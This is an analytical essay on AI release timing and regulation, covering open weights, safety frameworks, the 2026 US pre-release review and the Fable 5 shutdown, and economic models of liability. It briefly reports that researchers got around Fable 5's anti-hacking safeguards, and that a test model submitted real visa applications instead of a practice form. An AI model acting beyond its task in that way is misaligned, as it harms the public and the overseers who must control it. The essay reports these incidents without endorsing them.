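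Withdrawing a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers becomes harder later but remains possible. It would annoy customers, who may be locked in, but OpenAI showed in Italy that it can cut off access across a whole country. A developer that publishes open weights can't withdraw the copies that others have already downloaded.

Meta's Llama models are the best-known case. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of the first version only to researchers it had approved, but about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to copy. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, had warned that same month that limiting who may download a model is unreliable, because researchers share things with one another. Staged releases can leak too, as when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer put a hosted version online, an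 example Solaiman describes. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 openly, and most businesses could use it for free. Solaiman also notes that people who have downloaded a model can more easily weaken or disable its safety controls.

Lawmakers can't recall a model once its weights are published, though they can still punish misuse, forbid companies to host it and restrict the next one. People can still do anything with Llama 2 that they could in 2023, so a rule against releasing equally capable models would no longer keep that ability from the public. But lawmakers mostly worry about frontier models, which soon become far more capable than any model already published, and Llama 2's release doesn't prevent them from restricting those.

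There is thin evidence that open weights also shaped what lawmakers wrote. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this kill switch as extending to copies and modified versions. Meta could hardly have shut down copies on other people's computers. The newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all omit the kill switch. That fits the claim that open weights made the requirement impractical, but companies that keep their weights private disliked it too, and CSIS attributes its disappearance to a general lack of support.

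The EU's AI Act provides a second test. It exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Meta's Llama probably doesn't qualify, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict very large users, and Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. This suggests that Llama didn't set the terms of the exemption.

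### A precedent of restraint

OpenAI tried to set the opposite precedent with GPT-2 in 2019. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse, so it spread the release over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how, during that time, the company gave four research institutions early access to study misuse and bias, and watched forums for signs of abuse. It found some talk of misuse, mostly from people without the skills to carry it out, and little sign that anyone had acted on it.

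Some developers followed OpenAI's example of limiting GPT-2's release. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released GROVER, a similar model, in stages, and the company Hugging Face held back some of its models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, rebuilt GPT-2 and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

Others refused, including a group at Brown University that published its own copy before OpenAI had released the full model, partly to show that it could be done. One member, Aaron Gokaslan, argued that the delay was too long, since people who find a flaw in software often wait only about a month before publishing it, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). OpenAI conceded that once it had described the model, it couldn't stop capable people from rebuilding it.

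A precedent for withholding models is much more fragile than a precedent for releasing them. If ten groups can build a model and nine withhold it, the tenth decides whether the public gets it. Restraint works better when very few companies can afford to build the model, as has increasingly been the case since 2019.

Large developers did become less open over time. Solaiman found that limited access to language models grew more common after GPT-2. OpenAI's example may have contributed, but a company that wants to sell access to a model also has a good commercial reason not to give the model away. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board should decide who gets early access, which would have made the practice closer to a rule. Developers mostly continued to choose the early users themselves.

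### Defaults that others have to contest

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a model and app for making short videos, at the end of September 2025. Shortly before the launch, the company told Hollywood studios and talent agencies that they would have to opt out if they didn't want their characters in users' videos, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Sam Altman says Sora will add ‘granular,’ opt-in copyright controls* (Ha, 2025). Normally anyone who wants to use a copyrighted character has to ask the owner first, so OpenAI's default shifted the burden of acting to the owners.

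The default lasted a few days. Studios and creators complained at once, and on 3 October Altman announced in *Sora update #1* that copyright owners would get a share of the revenue and controls "similar to the opt-in model" for people's likenesses.

Sora's opt-out default collapsed quickly because OpenAI was challenging existing copyright law, and the rights holders had money and lawyers. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told CNBC that many of the videos would infringe copyright and that OpenAI was inviting lawsuits. People with weaker legal claims waited longer. OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. more than two weeks after the launch, following complaints from his daughter, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*. A launch default probably lasts longest where the law is unclear and the people it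 harms are scattered, because some of them, such as an illustrator who has never heard of Sora, won't know to opt out.

The episode might still have helped OpenAI in later negotiations. Altman wrote that with a product on the market "we can do more than just theorize", and Disney later agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. The deal was entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licensing fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Those look like good terms for OpenAI, given that it had just annoyed Hollywood. But Disney may have wanted a share of OpenAI anyway, and nobody knows what it would have accepted if OpenAI had asked before launching.

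The Disney deal did not last long enough to become a model for others. In March 2026 OpenAI decided to close Sora to save computing power and concentrate on business products. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the deal ended before any money changed hands.

YouTube is a more encouraging precedent for a company that wants to launch first and negotiate later. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* describes the early site as full of infringing videos until a lawsuit pushed it to scan every upload. YouTube survived despite the cost of this duty, and Uber similarly won the right to operate along with rules it hadn't wanted.

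### From company policies to law

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of early practice becoming law. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers it will test a model for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months.

| Date | Step | What developers had to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
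| May 2024 | Seoul AI summit | Promise to publish a framework, with no penalty for failing |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Give a framework to the EU's AI Office, if they sign the code |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it, or risk a fine |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California |
| 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus a compulsory outside evaluation |

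Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and the number later rose to 20. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way to show compliance with the AI Act. California requires companies to publish their frameworks, whereas the EU lets them submit theirs privately.

The link between company practice and California's SB 53 is unusually well documented. Senator Scott Wiener's office, which wrote the bill, said in a press release that it "codifies" companies' voluntary commitments. Amodei told KQED that the testing and disclosure it requires are "something that Anthropic actually already does". CSIS finds the same pattern across US states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that resembled industry practice passed.

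Influence also ran from governments to companies. The Seoul promises came out of an intergovernmental summit, after weeks of negotiation with the companies. CSIS calls the process "coevolution", because many of the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on the American bills and the European code. Most of the state bills use the computing power threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order.

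Lawmakers seem to have started from what companies were already doing, and how far they went beyond it depended on politics. The drafters of SB 53 added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition from industry, while Illinois kept one.

They copied a policy document, which a developer can write without launching a model early. Policymakers in Sacramento might have listened less to Anthropic if it hadn't had a leading model, but releasing Claude a month sooner would hardly have mattered. Influencing rules this way gives a company a reason to publish its safety policy early, but almost no reason to hurry a release.

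### Did the first authors gain an advantage?

Anthropic and the other companies that wrote frameworks early probably saved some money, because they already had the staff and documents when the law arrived. A company without a framework had to start from nothing. But most of their main competitors also had frameworks by then, so the saving gave them little advantage over one another.

The design of SB 53 limits the advantage further. *Trust but Verify* explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management. Each developer can therefore keep its existing procedures. If California had instead required every developer to adopt Anthropic's risk categories and tests, OpenAI would have had to rebuild its procedures while Anthropic changed nothing.

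The larger gain was a lighter law. SB 1047 would have placed duties on data centres and auditors as well as developers, while SB 53 is "much narrower", according to the California Legislature's own analysis. If existing company frameworks helped persuade legislators that disclosure was enough, every large developer benefited, including those that wrote their frameworks last. The companies that wrote theirs first did the work of developing the format, much as the first maker of a new medical device has to find out what the regulator wants.

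A detailed framework can even become a liability. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published commitments, so each added commitment is another the developer could be fined for breaking. A month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when its safety measures fell behind. The timing alone doesn't show that the law influenced this decision, but the law didn't prevent it, because developers are held to their current commitments and may reduce them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the related point that SB 53 covers reporting and gives the state no authority over deployment.

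### Why would a developer support a rule?

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while trade groups such as the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber for Progress opposed it. Critics of such endorsements suspect an attempt to burden competitors, which economists call raising rivals' costs. If complying with a law costs every developer $10 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion and 20% for one that takes in $50 million. The large company may still gain overall if the small one leaves the market.

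This explanation fits some proposals better than others. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly called in 2023 for governments to license powerful models, and a licensing requirement can keep newcomers out altogether. SB 53's main duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which $10 million is at most 2% of revenue. The law therefore does little to hold back startups, but it could still hurt a large rival that had skimped on safety work.

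Anthropic gave a different reason. Without the law, it argued, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The release race has the same problem. Alder may be willing to spend two weeks on tests if Birch must too, but not if Birch will use those weeks to take its customers. A company in Alder's position would want the law to bind everyone to a duty it already accepts.

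Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 doesn't show which explanation is right, because either motive would lead it to support the law. SB 53 mostly requires what Anthropic was already doing, so complying took the company little extra work, whether it wanted to burden its rivals or hold them to the same standards. The endorsement also fits a less flattering motive that both camps tend to overlook, which is supporting a light law to avoid a stricter one. Anthropic praised SB 53 for leaving out the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

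A rule that burdens its supporter as much as its rivals would be a better test of the supporter's motives. Imagine a compulsory audit that costs Alder and Birch $20 million each and delays both launches by two weeks. Alder should still support the audit if it wants everyone to test properly. If it only wants to weaken Birch, it has little reason to do so, unless Birch is much poorer. Illinois's compulsory evaluations come close to such a rule, so it would help to know which developers argued for them before the vote and which tried to soften them.

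The existing evidence on Anthropic is mixed. It asked for SB 53 to be followed by rules requiring more detail about tests, which would burden Anthropic too. But its own proposal for legislators was one of the two lightest of the nine frameworks that CSIS compared, and the only one without security measures. Its decision to drop the promise to pause is equally consistent with being willing to accept a limit only if its competitors did too and with no longer wanting the limit.

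Internal documents could better distinguish the motives. A memo estimating how much a bill would cost competitors, or how many startups it would keep out, would support the critics. The company's account would gain support from a memo warning that a rival was about to cut its testing and that Anthropic would have to do the same unless the law stopped both companies.

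## What happened when the US government began reviewing models before release?

California's law on safety frameworks came two years after the first company framework, but in 2026 the federal government set up pre-release review in about four months. Under this review, a government body tests a model before the public can use it. Anthropic launched its most capable public model halfway through those four months, a week after the president ordered the system and before officials had drawn it up. The launch is the closest thing to a test of whether a company benefits from releasing a model before a rule is settled.

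### The model Anthropic held back

InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that could use it for defence.

Until then, the Trump administration had wanted little to do with AI safety. On his first day back in office, Trump scrapped President Biden's 2023 order, which had made developers share safety information with the government. By 5 May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) was reporting that the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models, and it attributed the change to Mythos. An AI safety campaigner told the news site NOTUS that this was "an immense shift"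 in tone.

The government got involved because of a model the public couldn't use. Withholding the model may have protected people from hackers, but Anthropic's account of what it could do was alarming enough to bring in regulators anyway.

### The order of 2 June

The White House planned to hold a signing for an AI executive order in May and invited the heads of AI companies, but abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer showed it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that reduced the period to 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description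 of the order as a victory for the industry.

That one edit to the draft cut the most that a review could cost a developer from about 27% of a model's lifetime revenue to 10%, at the usual rates of decline and market growth. Developers gained more from it than any of them could have gained by launching a few days early.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes sharing a model with the government voluntary. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework for sharing. The order covers models above a certain level of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests, so in June no developer could be sure whether its own model was covered.

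The 30 days end when the developer's other trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Alder, for example, might give its model to the government on 1 September, to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 October.

The order also rules out using its section on frontier models to create compulsory licences or approvals. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers "retain control over the timing of public release". That was a fair reading of the order, but this restriction applies only to that section, and the government had other powers over AI models.

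### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to selected partners, but has much stronger safeguards against misuse.

On 12 June, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported that the administration relied on voluntary cooperation and set no formal requirements for developers. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

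The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards meant to stop people using Fable 5 for hacking. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the Treasury Secretary about it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

### Two accounts of one Friday

Officials blamed Anthropic's attitude. One told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had not taken seriously a request to fix the problem and had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the White House had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that he had declined.

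A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that there was no retreat and that the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both imply that Anthropic didn't withdraw the model when officials asked. A company that wants to see the evidence first can easily look dismissive to an official who thinks the matter is urgent. The accounts do conflict on whether Anthropic turned down a request for a repair, and only a record of the calls could settle that.

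Administration officials and Anthropic also disagree about how serious the problem was. Officials told Fox Business that the method gave users the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic found that the method exposed none of those abilities, and that several older and weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models it had compared, which lets others check its claim, while officials published no comparable evidence.

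There is still a good argument for the government's concern. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic considered the version without safeguards too dangerous to release. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on the safeguards working, so it was reasonable to investigate a reported failure. It is less clear why the investigation required a worldwide shutdown with a few hours' notice. Ofonagoro's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* reported that export control specialists questioned whether the government had the legal authority to order it.

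The two sides settled within three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and federal agencies regained access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new filter against the reported method, which also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

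### Did Anthropic choose 9 June to get ahead of the framework?

No public document or testimony shows that Anthropic hurried the launch to get ahead of government review. One reason for the suspicion is that the launch came 53 days before the framework was due. The other is that Anthropic could have known in May that officials were considering a 90-day review, because it says it had been working with the government on the order's approach since about the third week of April. Knowing this would have given it a strong reason to hurry.

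By 9 June, most of that reason no longer applied. The signed order allowed 30 days at most, and developers could decline to take part. The order had no grandfather clause, so launching early secured no exemption. Any model ready in June or July would have come out before the framework, whatever its developer thought of the framework.

Anthropic's preparations don't look like an attempt to avoid scrutiny either. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards against hacking, and in the final weeks it had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms test those safeguards. Anthropic could still have wanted to avoid a formal month-long review, even if it was happy to accept informal testing on its own schedule.

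Several anonymous sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case. The claim suits officials who wanted to show that Anthropic had been warned. If it is true, the company can't have expected the launch to escape attention. But officials had not yet written the procedure they were supposedly testing, so on 12 June they could test only whether Anthropic would do as they asked.

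### GPT-5.6 goes second

The government treated OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, differently. On 24 June, twelve days after the Fable directive, Sam Altman told his staff that the government wanted the model released first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan traces the request to talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, and calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

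The arrangement closely resembled one the order had described, in which officials help a developer choose its early users, but the framework for it was still five weeks away. OpenAI could legally refuse, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best model overnight.

OpenAI announced a wide release after negotiating with the government. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that Altman called the process "very productive", while the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision to release. That statement is hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier comment to his staff that the government would approve access for each customer during the preview. Perhaps officials approved the early customers but took no formal position on the launch. Avoiding the word "approve" also let the White House say it had no licensing system.

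OpenAI probably had an easier time because it went second, although it also had better relations with the administration. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Anthropic was suing over it. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of going first from other differences between the companies. But the outcome fits the pattern among American device makers, where the first applicants waited longer for approval.

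Neither company liked being handled case by case, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in late June that both were pressing the administration to put the review process in writing.

### A finished framework that few people have read

The administration completed the framework on 1 August. Two days later, an official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House then showed the framework to selected technology companies.

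In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories, since officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

How much this favours large developers depends on what is in the document. Most small companies have no model near the threshold, so they lose little by not knowing the procedure. A company approaching the frontier loses more. Suppose Alder has read the framework and knows to hand over its model six weeks before launch, so the review runs alongside its own tests and doesn't delay the launch. A newcomer, Cedar, learns of the procedure only when an official calls, and has to postpone its launch by a month. At the usual rates, that delay costs Cedar 10%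 of the model's lifetime revenue. A developer of open weights has even more at stake because it can't recall its model.

The government has a decent reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because publishing them would help developers train for them and might help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the timetable, the list of offices involved or the grounds on which officials may ask for a delay, so the government could publish those and keep the tests classified.

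A lack of money may limit the reviews as much as secrecy does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year.

### Reporting rules in October

Next, in October, Anthropic disclosed an incident unrelated to any launch. A model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's real website when it was supposed to fill in a practice form. The department processed none of them.

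The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must report such incidents and repair the damage. The Turkish news agency Anadolu, citing Axios, reported that the task force regards this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step (Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. The obligation rests on the government's word, but few developers would want to risk ignoring it after what happened in June.

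Officials provided some of the details within a week. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The guidance covers cases in which a model takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets past its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected.

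These rules apply before a developer has chosen a release date, so it can't avoid them by launching early. They may also make candour riskier. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or a prosecutor can learn from a frank report what the company knew and when. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself, and the government responded by imposing a new duty on every developer.

### The position in December

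At the end of September, six companies signed an accord with the White House that promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the signatories agreed to deadlines in December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to hire outside auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for technical controls a month later. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

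Congress is considering stronger measures but has passed none of them. Three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

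### Who lost time?

Anthropic lost 19 days of sales. Whether that left it worse off depends on what it would otherwise have done. The table compares three courses of action, using the usual rates of decline and market growth. It assumes that rivals' launch dates stay the same and that customers come back.

| Course | Sales lost, counted from 9 June | Share of lifetime revenue lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
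| Launch on 9 June, withdraw on 12 June, return on 1 July | 19 days | 6% |
| Give the government 30 days from 9 June, then launch | 30 days | 10% |
| Wait for the framework on 1 August, then allow 30 days | 83 days | 25% |

On these figures, Anthropic lost less by launching before the rule was settled than it would have by waiting, even with the shutdown. But the comparison overstates the case for launching early, because Anthropic couldn't have known that the controls would last less than three weeks. A former Trump official told Fox Business at the time that they might not be lifted easily. Suppose a shutdown could instead last for the model's whole commercial life. A developer facing such a shutdown would do better to wait out the 30 days before launching if it put the chance of a permanent ban above about 4%, and to wait for the framework if it put the chance above about 20%.

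The review would also add no delay if it overlapped with work the developer had to do anyway. Anthropic was already letting the government test the safeguards in the weeks before launch. If officials had raised their objection then, the company could have trained the extra filter before 9 June.

Anthropic's share of business customers in Ramp's data rose between April and August despite the shutdown, though it might have risen further without it. Commentators had expected lasting commercial damage, and SiliconANGLE predicted that Anthropic would lose substantial business revenue and some of its reputation as a reliable supplier. Any such loss was small compared with the company's growth.

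For weeks OpenAI could sell GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, but it never had to withdraw a model that customers had built on. Customers abroad did worse. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, only American organisations could use it, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

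Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two critics of heavy AI regulation, warned that unexplained export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models" (quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, 2026). There is little sign of that so far. Google and OpenAI both released several models that autumn, and OpenAI cited its own safety tests when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra.

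### Who gained a seat in the talks?

After the dispute, Anthropic worked more closely with the government. It promised officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for judging how serious a safeguard failure is. If officials adopt it, Anthropic will have helped write the standard they use to decide when to intervene. A source told Axios that the government might never have imposed the export controls if such a scale had existed in June.

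But Anthropic was involved in policy discussions before it launched Fable 5. It says it began working on the order's approach about two weeks after it disclosed Mythos, a model it was refusing to release. OpenAI negotiated with officials without launching first, and Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX all joined the September accord. Companies seem to have been included because they had models or chips that officials cared about, so a developer doesn't need to rush a launch to take part.

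### Did the early release weaken regulation or hasten it?

Nothing suggests that launching Fable 5 weakened the rules. The one clear concession to industry, the cut from 90 days to 30, came a week before the launch and was the result of company lobbying. By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, but the government still had it switched off within hours. Uber's popularity took time to turn into political pressure, and Fable 5 had only three days.

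The launch more plausibly hastened regulation, though more through what officials did than through formal rules. On 2 June the government promised not to use the order to require permission for releases. By the end of the month, officials had forced one model off the market and were choosing the first customers for another. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that a member of the House introduced a bill on 25 June to make developers report dangerous capabilities. The framework arrived on the date set before the launch, and the October rules followed from a testing accident that would have happened without the launch.

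Even the change in practice may have been caused more by the models' capabilities than by Anthropic's timing. Because of Mythos, the White House already believed it needed to see such systems early, and officials worried that GPT-5.6 could be misused. They might have asked for a staged release even if Fable 5 had never launched. Correspondence between OpenAI and the National Cyber Director's office from before 12 June could help settle this. If officials were already asking OpenAI to stagger GPT-5.6, the Fable launch changed very little, but if they first asked after the launch, Anthropic's release probably brought forward the controls on GPT-5.6.

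## Which policies would reduce the pressure to release early?

Qi compares four policies in the two-developer model, with the first to release winning 70% of the market. A minimum standard forbids releasing a model below a set quality. A safety tax charges developers for the harm done by a model of the quality they release. Voluntary commitments are public promises not to release before a certain date. A waiting period requires a developer to hold its model back for a fixed time after declaring it finished.

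| Policy | Date of first release | Social welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period of 0.19 | 0.38 | -1.144 |
| None | 0.38 | -0.587 |
| Safety tax | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| Binding commitments | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Best minimum standard | 2.64 | 0.705 |

The best minimum standard is a quality of 0.93, which developers can't reach until time 2.64. This standard ends the race to release early because no developer can launch before then, and none gains by waiting longer.

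A weak standard can lower welfare if one developer would otherwise wait to release. Qi concludes that any standard between the racing quality and this ideal is better than none, but that assumes both developers would otherwise release at 0.38. The payoffs imply that one of them would wait until 2.40, which puts welfare without a policy at about 0.06. Suppose the law requires a quality of 0.48, which takes until 0.65 to reach. The leader has to improve its model, but its rival now prefers to launch at the same time, because half the market at 0.65 is worth 0.22 to it and 30% at 2.40 is worth only 0.21. The public gets two mediocre models instead of one bad and one good, and welfare falls to about -0.06.

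A standard also needs a measurable criterion. Qi notes that a standard nobody can define has the same effect as a delay, and cites the EU's late technical standards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. An evaluation acts as a minimum standard only if a bad result stops the launch.

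The tax works because a model released at 0.38 does more harm (0.46) than it is worth to users (0.32), so the tax would exceed the developer's revenue. It closes 54% of the gap between the race and the best outcome, and about the same share if the second developer waits. The race continues because the first developer to release still gets 70% of whatever remains after tax.

Reducing the first-mover advantage has almost as large an effect. If the leader's share falls from 70% to 60%, the first release moves to 0.72 without a tax. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which give customers a cheap alternative. Qi warns that this could backfire, since a leader that expects a free competing model may hurry to earn what it can before that model arrives.

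### Does a waiting period backfire?

Qi finds that a waiting period makes models worse if developers must submit them for review and can't change them afterwards. The developer still wants to release at time 0.38, so with a wait of 0.19 it submits the model at time 0.19. The public gets the model on the same date as before, but its quality is 0.17 instead of 0.32.

This doesn't follow from Qi's own equations. A developer that submitted first at 0.19 would earn about 0.12, but it could earn 0.21 by letting its rival go first, so it has no reason to submit that early. The wait delays the leader's and the follower's income equally, so it doesn't change the relative value of leading and following. Both developers submit when they would otherwise have released. Quality stays the same, and each model arrives 0.19 later.

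If developers can keep improving the model during the wait, Qi says that releases come later and at a higher quality. But this assumes that developers submit no earlier than they would have launched. They would do better to submit at 0.19, keep working and release at 0.38, as they would have without the rule. Qi seems to have combined the early submission from this case with the frozen model from the other case.

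A frozen review can still lower quality when a developer must meet a date that the rule doesn't change. If Alder wants to launch on 10 September to beat a foreign competitor that needs no review, a 30-day freeze means it must stop work on 11 August.

Qi lists three conditions for the backfire: a frozen model, intense competition, and an advantage that begins with the announcement instead of the release. The 30-day US review clearly meets only the competition condition. Customers can't buy a model that is still under review, and Anthropic was strengthening the safeguards on Fable 5 while the government tested them. A developer could improve the filters around a trained model without changing the model itself. The government hasn't published the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether a change would restart the 30 days.

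China comes closer to Qi's assumption. Since August 2023, generative AI services there have had to pass a security assessment before launch, and Qi says the version under review is frozen during the assessment. Nobody has yet shown that this made Chinese models worse.

### How much should a developer pay for an accident?

Choi and colleagues derive a simple rule for liability:

L = D / (1 + C).

D is the total harm an unsafe model causes, C is a safe model's benefit to consumers, and L is what the developer pays. All three are multiples of the developer's profit from a safe model. If D = 12 and C = 2, then L = 4, the figure in the earlier examples.

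The developer should pay only a third of the damage because it receives only a third of the benefit. A safe model is worth 3 to society (1 in profit and 2 to consumers) and an unsafe one costs 12, so society risks 4 for every 1 it might gain. Paying a third of the damage (L = 4) gives the developer the same ratio of loss to gain. If it had to pay all 12, it would be too cautious. With a test that catches 80% of unsafe models, society does best if a lone developer releases immediately whenever the risk is below 23.8%, but under full liability the developer would do so only below 9.4%.

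Setting liability at the right level doesn't end the race between firms, because much of what a developer gains by releasing first comes from its rival. In the earlier example with perfect tests and a 22% risk, liability of 4 aligns the joint interest of Alder and Birch with the public's, so the two firms together do best if both wait. But if the first mover keeps 70% of the later market, each firm still gains at the other's expense by releasing while the other waits.

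An official could stop this race by raising L to about 4.8, at which point waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does. The level needed depends on the first mover's share and on how similar the two models' risks are, and nobody can measure either well. An L that high would also make a developer without rivals more cautious than it should be. Choi and colleagues therefore favour direct regulation based on risk assessment, especially where developers rush only because they expect others to.

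Another weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer worth $10 billion has no more to lose from a $500 billion disaster than from a $10 billion one. Insurance may not cover the rest, since major insurers have tried to exclude AI from corporate policies.

### Testing on a few users first

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) starts from the fact that developers and regulators disagree about the risks. Suppose a model would earn $50 million but might do $1 billion of damage, and the regulator puts the chance of damage at 10% while the developer puts it at 1%. Even if the developer is liable for all the damage, it expects to pay only $10 million and releases the model, while the regulator expects a loss of $100 million.

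Charging the $100 million in advance would stop that release, but it wouldn't lead the developer to run the right test. An optimistic developer expects good results and a profitable launch, so it wants a larger test than the regulator does. The regulator could adjust the tax for this optimism if it knew what the developer believed, but developers would pretend to be worried in order to pay less.

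Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage approval process. The regulator would allow low-risk models to be released immediately and require other models to be tested first on a set number of users. After the test, it would either approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the model.

The size of the test depends on how much officials expect to learn. Suppose a country has 100 million households, and that a test on one million of them would certainly reveal any problem, while a test on 250,000 would reveal it half the time. If the value of the information per household is 1% of the expected harm to society per test user, the best test has 250,000 users. An optimistic developer that puts the figure at 1.6% would choose 640,000. The regulator can set the limit at 250,000 without knowing the developer's estimate, because every developer in the model wants at least that many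 users.

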